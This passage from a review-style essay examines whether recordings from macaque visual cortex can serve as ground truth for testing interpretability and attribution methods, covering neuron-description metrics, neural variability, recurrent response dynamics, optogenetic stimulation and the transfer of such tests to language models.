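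*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study of language areas in the human brain, gives an idea of what recordings might reveal. The team fitted encoding models to fMRI responses from three people who had listened to 20 hours of stories. A language model summarised in a short phrase what drove each voxel's model, and the team checked that new text written from the phrase also drove the model. They then scanned the same people with new stories, in which each paragraph matched the phrase for one voxel. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others, compared with about half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, against an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. Noise may explain some of the ten failures, but testing only on the encoding model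 would have missed all of them.

### Sufficient but not specific

A description can correctly predict what excites a neuron and still be too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If $A$ is the set of pictures that activate the unit and $C$ the set that fits the description, then

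$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}.$$

The description "dog" has a precision of 1 because both dogs activate the unit, but a recall of 0.67 because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and only "pet" scores 1 on both.

A test that generates pictures from a description and checks whether they excite the unit measures precision, so the description "dog" would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests based on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too specific, and that researchers should not rely on them alone. Lad and colleagues used this kind of test. If the eye neuron responds equally well to any dark blob, testing it with pictures of glossy spheres will not reveal that. Similarly, a neuron that responds to either a curve or a red patch could get a description that mentions only curves,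 if curves fill its top 15 photographs.

Scoring only the best picture would let descriptions that are too general pass as well. If just one in five pictures drawn from a description reached the top 5%, the best of 15 would still reach it about 96% of the time.

Earlier work on language models shows that a description can score well on a one-sided test and still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL, a smaller model. All had scored at least 0.8 on the original test, which correlated real activations with those GPT-4 predicted from the description. Huang and colleagues checked whether each unit responded to all the text that fitted its description and to no other text. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The original test had used only ten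 text samples per unit, half of them chosen because they activated it strongly, so it rarely included text that fitted the description but left the unit inactive.

Lad and colleagues wrote one description for each end of a neuron's response range and report no test of rival descriptions. Their random photographs are a weak substitute for such a test, because generated pictures may tend to show one sharp object in the middle, which might excite many V4 neurons whatever the description. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would be a better control.

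Some indirect evidence suggests that the descriptions are not interchangeable. For every pair of neurons, the team measured the similarity between their descriptions and the similarity between the population responses that the model predicted for their preferred photographs. The two similarities had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, compared with values near zero when the neurons were shuffled. The descriptions therefore distinguish broad groups of neurons, such as those that prefer eyes and those that prefer grids, but they might not distinguish two neurons in the same group.

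Antonello and colleagues ran into this problem with three brain areas that respond to places. The stories written for each area drove all three. The team then looked for descriptions that would drive one area and suppress the other two. In a new scan, this worked for two of the three areas, with the descriptions "location names" and, for the parahippocampal place area, "unappetizing foods". As "unappetizing foods" illustrates, a phrase that separates an area from its neighbours need not be a good summary of what the area responds to.

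Specificity can also be part of how the software chooses a description. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Features* introduced MILAN, which labels a unit with the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log\frac{p(d\mid E)}{p(d)},$$

where $E$ is the set of image regions that activate the unit. A phrase that would suit almost any image, such as "an object", has a high probability with or without $E$, so it scores close to zero.

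Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a finished description with measures that penalise both kinds of error. Five of the 18 measures they examined did so reliably, including the correlation between a unit's activation and how well the description fits each input. Correlation was also the best at picking out the correct description for units whose function was known, such as the outputs of a classifier. It would be easy to apply to an encoding model. A language model would rate how well a description fits each of many randomly chosen photographs, and the tester would correlate the ratings with the encoding model's predicted responses. The sample would have to be large, since a feature that appears in one photograph in a thousand would appear only about ten times in 10,000.

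The dot-selective V4 neurons of Cowley and colleagues could provide a known answer for such a test, because recordings have established which dot sizes and numbers they prefer. If the software described one as a detector of animal eyes, the recordings would show that the description was too narrow.

### Single neurons and combinations of neurons

All these descriptions assume that a single neuron is a sensible thing to describe. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons, called directions. They scored each neuron or direction by how similar its five most exciting images were to one another, according to a network trained to judge visual similarity. They found the directions with K-means clustering, which groups images that produce similar patterns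 of activity across all the neurons.

The team first checked the similarity measure against human judgments. In an earlier experiment, participants saw images that strongly or weakly excited a unit in a classifier, then guessed which of two new images would also excite it. The measure predicted their choices moderately well for early layers, scoring up to 0.71 where 0.5 is chance, and less well for later ones. This is a slight concern for the brain data, which come largely from IT.

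In an early ResNet50 layer with 256 units, the directions had more coherent images than single units or directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Klindt and colleagues then analysed the recorded responses of 449 IT sites to 1,379 images, and of 159 neurons in a face patch to 2,100 pictures of faces. They repeated the guessing task using the similarity measure instead of people. The guesses were correct more often for directions than for single neurons or sites in both datasets, and the same was true of human fMRI data.

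The sum of two randomly chosen neurons usually had less coherent preferred images than the better neuron alone, although some pairs improved.

Part of the advantage of directions may come from the method. Clustering gathers images that produce similar activity in hundreds of neurons, whereas a single neuron's top images only need to activate that neuron strongly. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between units and directions in untrained networks, so the gap alone is not evidence that a system has learned to store features in combinations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic scores for transformers. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt and others repeat the conclusion that combinations are on average easier to interpret.

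The two studies of visual cortex are compatible. Lad and colleagues found that most single neurons have a describable preference, but they did not test whether combinations of neurons would be easier to describe. Klindt and colleagues worked directly from recordings, so errors in a fitted model could not affect their results, but a neuron's five best images out of 1,379 may not show what it prefers most. Encoding models could predict responses to many more images. Researchers could search the same 1.2 million photographs for those that most strongly activate single model neurons and combinations of them, describe what each responds to, and compare how well the descriptions predict responses to randomly chosen photographs.

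## Where a biological neuron differs from a network unit

A unit in an artificial network returns the same number every time it gets the same input, but a visual neuron's response varies. Neurons also differ from units in several other ways that limit what a benchmark built on recorded neurons can test.

### Responses that vary with noise and state

*Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos* describes calcium imaging of 2,146 V1 neurons and 2,492 V4 neurons in two macaques, which watched the same videos ten times. The videos accounted for a median of 16% of the variance in V1 responses and 12% in V4. The rest came from the cells' own variability and from recording noise. For a cell at 12%, the noise-ceiling formula implies that the stimulus accounts for 58% of the variance in the average response over ten repeats, and that reaching 90% takes 66 repeats.

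A fitted model does not have this variability, because fitting averages over the cell's varying responses during the recording. Cadena and colleagues showed most of their images only once, so for those images the model's prediction estimates an average response that they did not measure. A heatmap explains this average, and any known answer from the animal has some statistical uncertainty.

Some of the variability depends on the animal's state. *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* notes that a neuron's total variability changes when a stimulus appears and when the animal attends selectively. Training matters too. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, followed V4 activity for weeks while two monkeys learned to tell apart orientations in flickering noise.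 They measured how much information the recorded neurons shared:

$$I_{\text{redundancy}}=I_{\text{shuffle}}-I_{\text{real}} .$$

$I_{\text{real}}$ is the information about orientation in the neurons' joint activity, and $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ is the same quantity after the trials are shuffled to remove correlated fluctuations. For example, two equally informative neurons with a noise correlation of 0.25 might have an $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ of 2 and an $I_{\text{real}}$ of 1.6, so the redundancy is 0.4.

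Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training, and by the end about half of the average neuron's information was redundant. Redundancy did not consistently increase in recordings of the same neurons on the same days while the monkeys only watched. Liu and colleagues think feedback spreads information between neurons during the task, including information from earlier in the trial. If so, part of a V4 response during a task comes from outside the cell's receptive field or from several hundred milliseconds earlier. A heatmap of the current image within the receptive field would leave that part out.

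The safest course is to measure the known answer with the monkey in the same state as when the data used to fit the model were recorded, usually looking at a dot. The answer then holds for passive viewing but may not hold for a monkey doing a task.

A neuron's response can also depend on the preceding image. This may have affected the data of Cadena and colleagues, who showed their photographs with no blank screen in between. Random ordering turns this effect into noise. A masking experiment uses dozens of nearly identical versions of one photograph, so the experimenter should scatter them among other images. Otherwise the neuron may adapt to whatever the versions share.

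### Early and late responses to the same image

A neuron's response to a single image also changes from moment to moment. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, 2019) recorded from 424 IT sites in two monkeys. They compared 266 "challenge" images, on which monkeys and people did much better than AlexNet, with 149 on which AlexNet did about as well.

IT began to respond to the challenge images and the other images at the same time, but a decoder reading the object's identity from IT activity typically took 145 milliseconds to match the monkeys' accuracy on the challenge images, compared with 115 on the others. Feedforward networks explained about half of the image-driven variance at the start of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds. The team attributes the late activity to recurrent connections, which carry signals within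 an area or back from later areas. They saw the same pattern when the monkeys only watched the images, so the pattern does not depend strongly on the task.

MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates* describes a follow-up in which researchers used drugs to partly inactivate a region of prefrontal cortex. Recognition and IT activity both got worse, especially for images that feedforward models had handled poorly.

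Neural activity changes substantially even within the time window that many studies average over. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 and IT simultaneously while two monkeys viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 120 milliseconds. The early predictions resembled the early layers of an image classifier, and the later ones resembled its deeper layers.

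A linear decoder that predicted the category from IT's average signal between 70 and 170 milliseconds was right 24.6% of the time, where guessing would give 1%. A small recurrent network that received 20 successive time steps reached 42.5%. It also had later data, up to 240 milliseconds, which may explain part of the gain. However, the best single time step from the whole range gave only 23.5%, and shuffling the steps during training lowered the recurrent network's score to 30%, so the order seems to carry information. These results come mainly from local field potentials, which pool electrical activity around each electrode, but the recurrent decoder also did best on multi-unit spikes.

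An encoding model that predicts one spike count cannot represent any of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell fires $4a$ spikes early in its response and $5b-3a$ spikes late, where $a$ and $b$ measure two features of the image. The total is $a+5b$. For an image with $a=b=1$ and a blank baseline, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Spike count explained | Feature $a$ | Feature $b$ |
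|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 0 |
| Late | −3 | 5 |
| Total | 1 | 5 |

The map for the total is the sum of the other two, so the opposite effects of feature $a$ nearly cancel. Someone who had only the total would conclude that $a$ hardly matters, although it causes the entire early response. Fitting a separate output for each time window would avoid this, but each window contains fewer spikes, so the measurements would be noisier.

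Adding recurrent connections to the model is less certain to help. In Kar, Kubilius and colleagues' data, shallow recurrent networks predicted late responses better than ordinary feedforward networks did, but so did very deep feedforward networks. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 IT sites during 300-millisecond videos. Recurrent networks predicted these IT responses no better than feedforward networks did, and networks trained on video did modestly better for late responses.

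Dunnhofer and colleagues also replaced the objects in the videos with random pixels that moved in the same way. A decoder trained on ordinary videos could still read the direction of motion from IT activity, but decoders that used the networks' features performed at chance. A heatmap from any of these networks would provide little information about IT for such a stimulus.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks with people on partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled objects. Larger networks, recurrent or not, were more similar to people in which conditions were hard for them. This is evidence about behaviour, not neurons, but it is consistent with the fact that a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps computes the same function as some deeper feedforward network. For a heatmap of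 the input, whether the model predicts each stage of the response therefore matters more than whether it contains loops.

### Reading and editing the circuit

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists reasons why artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. A researcher can read every connection and its weight, switch off any unit, or rewrite part of the network. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares studying a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program.

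Even identifying a cortical neuron's inputs requires a major experiment. *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation* explains that a cell may have thousands of candidate inputs, too many to test one by one in a practical amount of time. It introduces a method that stimulates many neurons at once and is about ten times faster. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* reports stimulating groups of neurons in one mouse visual area, with nearly single-cell precision, while recording from more than seven others.

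The tools used in macaques are generally coarser, but researchers can now identify a cell's type with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. In *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, Su and El-Shamayleh (2026) identified 59 excitatory and 60 inhibitory V4 neurons by their fast responses to blue light. Both types responded selectively to the orientation of bars. Many excitatory neurons were also selective for the contours of more complex shapes, but only one inhibitory neuron was.

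A fact like this could test an explanation of a model's inner workings. In the dot detector that Cowley and colleagues analyzed, the excitatory filters respond to rounded corners and the inhibitory ones to large edges, which is at least compatible with the new recordings. But a filter in that model is inhibitory only because of the sign of a weight, and no one has matched any of the filters to a cell.

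Stimulating neurons shows what their activity does, which a heatmap of an encoding model does not show. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, used light to activate about a cubic millimetre of IT at a time. Two monkeys learned to report the stimulation while looking at a picture. Software then gradually altered the pictures, keeping the changes that the monkeys mistook for stimulation. The final versions fooled them about 70% of the time, so these pictures probably resemble what stimulation made the monkeys see.

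What a site contributes to perception seems to depend on the image in view. If a site stood for one feature, stimulating it should add that feature to any picture. But when an object-recognition program labelled the altered pictures, the labels added for one site on different pictures overlapped by 0% in one monkey and 7% in the other. The overlap between different sites was no lower. The light array could not record neural activity, so the preferred images of the stimulated cells are unknown.

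In *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026) combined optogenetic stimulation with recording in one macaque. Light added about as many spikes when the screen was blank as when it showed an object, but their detection analysis gave a true-positive rate of 74% with a blank screen and 92% with images. They suggest that later brain areas respond to total activity, which stimulation alone is less likely to push over a threshold.

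A model can also match a neuron's responses to images but fail to predict its responses to direct stimulation. IT neurons typically fire strongly at first, then settle to a lower rate. In *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT*, Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2026) fitted this decline for each neuron by adjusting how quickly units in a network adapt. They then drove the units directly and compared their responses with those of neurons stimulated directly with light. The fitted adaptation reproduced the responses to weak light but not to strong light, so interactions with other neurons must contribute.

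Electrical stimulation has given mixed results so far. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* used a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex to select IT electrodes and pictures that should bias a monkey's choices. In the first experiment, the predicted and actual changes in choices correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but the choices did not shift reliably in the intended direction. In the second experiment, which used one monkey, the choices did shift as intended, but the correlation was only 0.09. The researchers had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes, so it is unclear how much the model helped.

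None of these techniques can follow the signal from one feature through a chain of identified V4 or IT cells. The scores that an attribution method assigns to a network's hidden units or connections therefore cannot be checked against a biological answer in these areas. The retina is an exception, because drug experiments had already separated its pathways. A tester can still check the scores on the encoding model itself by switching units off.

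### The status of a model neuron

A model neuron is neither a biological neuron nor a unit that the backbone learned. It is a fitted sum of the backbone's features, $\hat r=\sum_k w_k\phi_k(x)$, sometimes followed by a simple output function. For the plain sum, several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, give pixel $i$ the score

$$R_i(\hat r)=\sum_k w_k\,R_i(\phi_k).$$

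A model neuron's heatmap is a weighted sum of the heatmaps for an image classifier's features. If a pixel scores 0.3 for one feature and 0.4 for another, and the weights are 2 and −1, the pixel's score for the model neuron is 0.2. A classifier's score for "dog" is usually a weighted sum of features too, so testing attribution on a model neuron is the same as testing it on an artificial network with a new output.

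The best reason to use a neuron is that measured responses fix the weights, and separate experiments can establish facts about the same cell, such as its receptive field. Picking the weights at random would give a tester as many outputs as needed, but without those measurements. Nobody has comparable measurements for a "dog" output either. If a heatmap gives high scores to regions that don't affect the cell, then the method, the weights or the backbone must be at fault.

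Fitting only the readout to the recordings selects among features the model learned by classifying photographs. Karantzas and colleagues also trained the backbone on neural data, which gives the recordings more influence over the model. In both cases, the recordings constrain the model mainly for images like those shown during recording, and the fitted weights can be misleading even for those images.

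Olah's essay raises a related doubt about images synthesised from such models. In an artificial network, anything in a unit's most exciting image is there because it made the unit more active. When the image comes from a model fitted to a biological neuron, it may contain something that excites the model but that the neuron doesn't need. A successful closed-loop test shows only that the whole image excites the neuron. To find out which parts the neuron needs, an experimenter would also have to remove parts of the image and record again.

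### A few hundred cells

According to Olah, human V1 has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of the classifier InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, because a convolutional network reuses the same weights at every position, so a researcher can study all of them. Cadena and colleagues recorded 458 V1 neurons, which would be about three in a million of a population the size of human V1. The sample is less sparse than that figure suggests, because cortex also has many cells with similar preferences at different positions, though these cells are not exact copies.

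The sample is also uneven. About 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory, so recordings that don't identify cell types contain few inhibitory ones. Accuracy thresholds then remove the cells that models predict poorly, including almost half of the V4 neurons in Karantzas and colleagues' study. A benchmark restricted to the remaining cells could make attribution look more reliable than it would be for V4 as a whole.

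Nor do 400 model neurons on one backbone amount to 400 independent tests. If a method's errors on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the average error over $n$ model neurons is only as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With $n=400$ and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Using several different backbones would probably improve the test more than adding neurons to the same one.

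Tests on a biological neuron are also harder to repeat or extend. Researchers anywhere can examine the same unit in InceptionV1, such as unit 447 in one of its layers, which Olah's colleagues all know as a car detector. They usually can't record from the same neuron again once the probe is removed. Other laboratories could score new attribution methods on published responses to masked photographs, but they couldn't try a different mask on the same cell.

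### Single neurons and directions

A benchmark on model neurons also depends on the assumption that a single neuron is worth explaining. Many interpretability researchers have moved away from single units. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference, quotes Bricken and colleagues, who wrote in an Anthropic paper that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many units respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

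Suppose two neurons respond with $r_1=a+b$ and $r_2=a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are again two features. Neither neuron is selective for $a$ alone, but half their sum is $a$, so a search for clean features should include the sum, which is a direction in the space of the two responses. Klindt and colleagues found that directions in IT tend to have more coherent preferred images than single neurons do, which suggests that something similar may happen in cortex. Shahbazi and colleagues' stimulation results also fit the idea that the brain interprets each site's activity in the context of the others.

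A single neuron is still a valid test case. Attribution for $r_1$ has a correct answer whether or not anyone finds the mixture meaningful, and physiologists have measured far more tuning curves for cells than for directions. A neuron is also a physical cell that sends its own spikes to other cells, whereas a researcher has to choose which direction to study.

Recordings could test both at once. If an experimenter records many neurons together while showing masked photographs, a mask's effect on any direction is the same weighted sum of its effects on the neurons. In the example, if a mask lowers $r_1$ by 6 spikes and $r_2$ by 2, it lowers $a$ by 4. The experimenter would need no extra presentations, provided the masks cover regions that matter to enough of the recorded cells. Correlated noise would remain a problem, because recording more neurons does not average it away.

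### From visual neurons to language models

Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience has to offer interpretability. He, Achterberg and colleagues want to apply its tools to interpretability, and PRISM, a reading club at Harvard, has compared the two fields since autumn 2025. In *Interpretability*, a talk about work at Anthropic, Batson (2026) likens trained networks to biological systems, full of accidents of their history. Batson also says that interpretability still lacks a strong theory of how the networks' internal structures arise.

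Olah instead concludes that if brains are still poorly understood after decades of work, researchers who study artificial networks should exploit every advantage they have over neuroscientists. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* reports that Olah told the Cosyne audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and asked neuroscientists for help. It agrees about the technical advantages but says the request missed the point for people who want to understand animals.

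Olah's argument is a reason for benchmark designers to prefer tests such as Rao and colleagues' disconnected photographs, where editing the network makes part of the answer certain with almost no effort. A recorded neuron is slower to work with, noisier and less accessible, but it provides an answer that the benchmark's designer did not build in.

Language models differ greatly from visual neurons, so a method's score on visual neurons may not carry over to them. Integrated gradients can move gradually from a grey image to a photograph, but it has no such path through real words, as in the *XAI-Units* trigger-word test. A V4 cell also has a roughly fixed receptive field, while the word that matters to a language model can appear anywhere in the text.

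The target of explanation often differs too. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude in which it had amplified an internal pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in conversations. Explaining such a pattern means tracing what activates it inside the network and how it changes the output. Recordings from V4 and IT can't yet provide a known answer for either.

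Some failures should carry over regardless, such as the coding error in Captum. A method that gives zero to two inputs because their effects cancel can do so with words as easily as with pixels. Good scores are harder to transfer. Running the same methods on model neurons and on language models with planted trigger words would show whether methods that do well on the neurons also do well on the language models.
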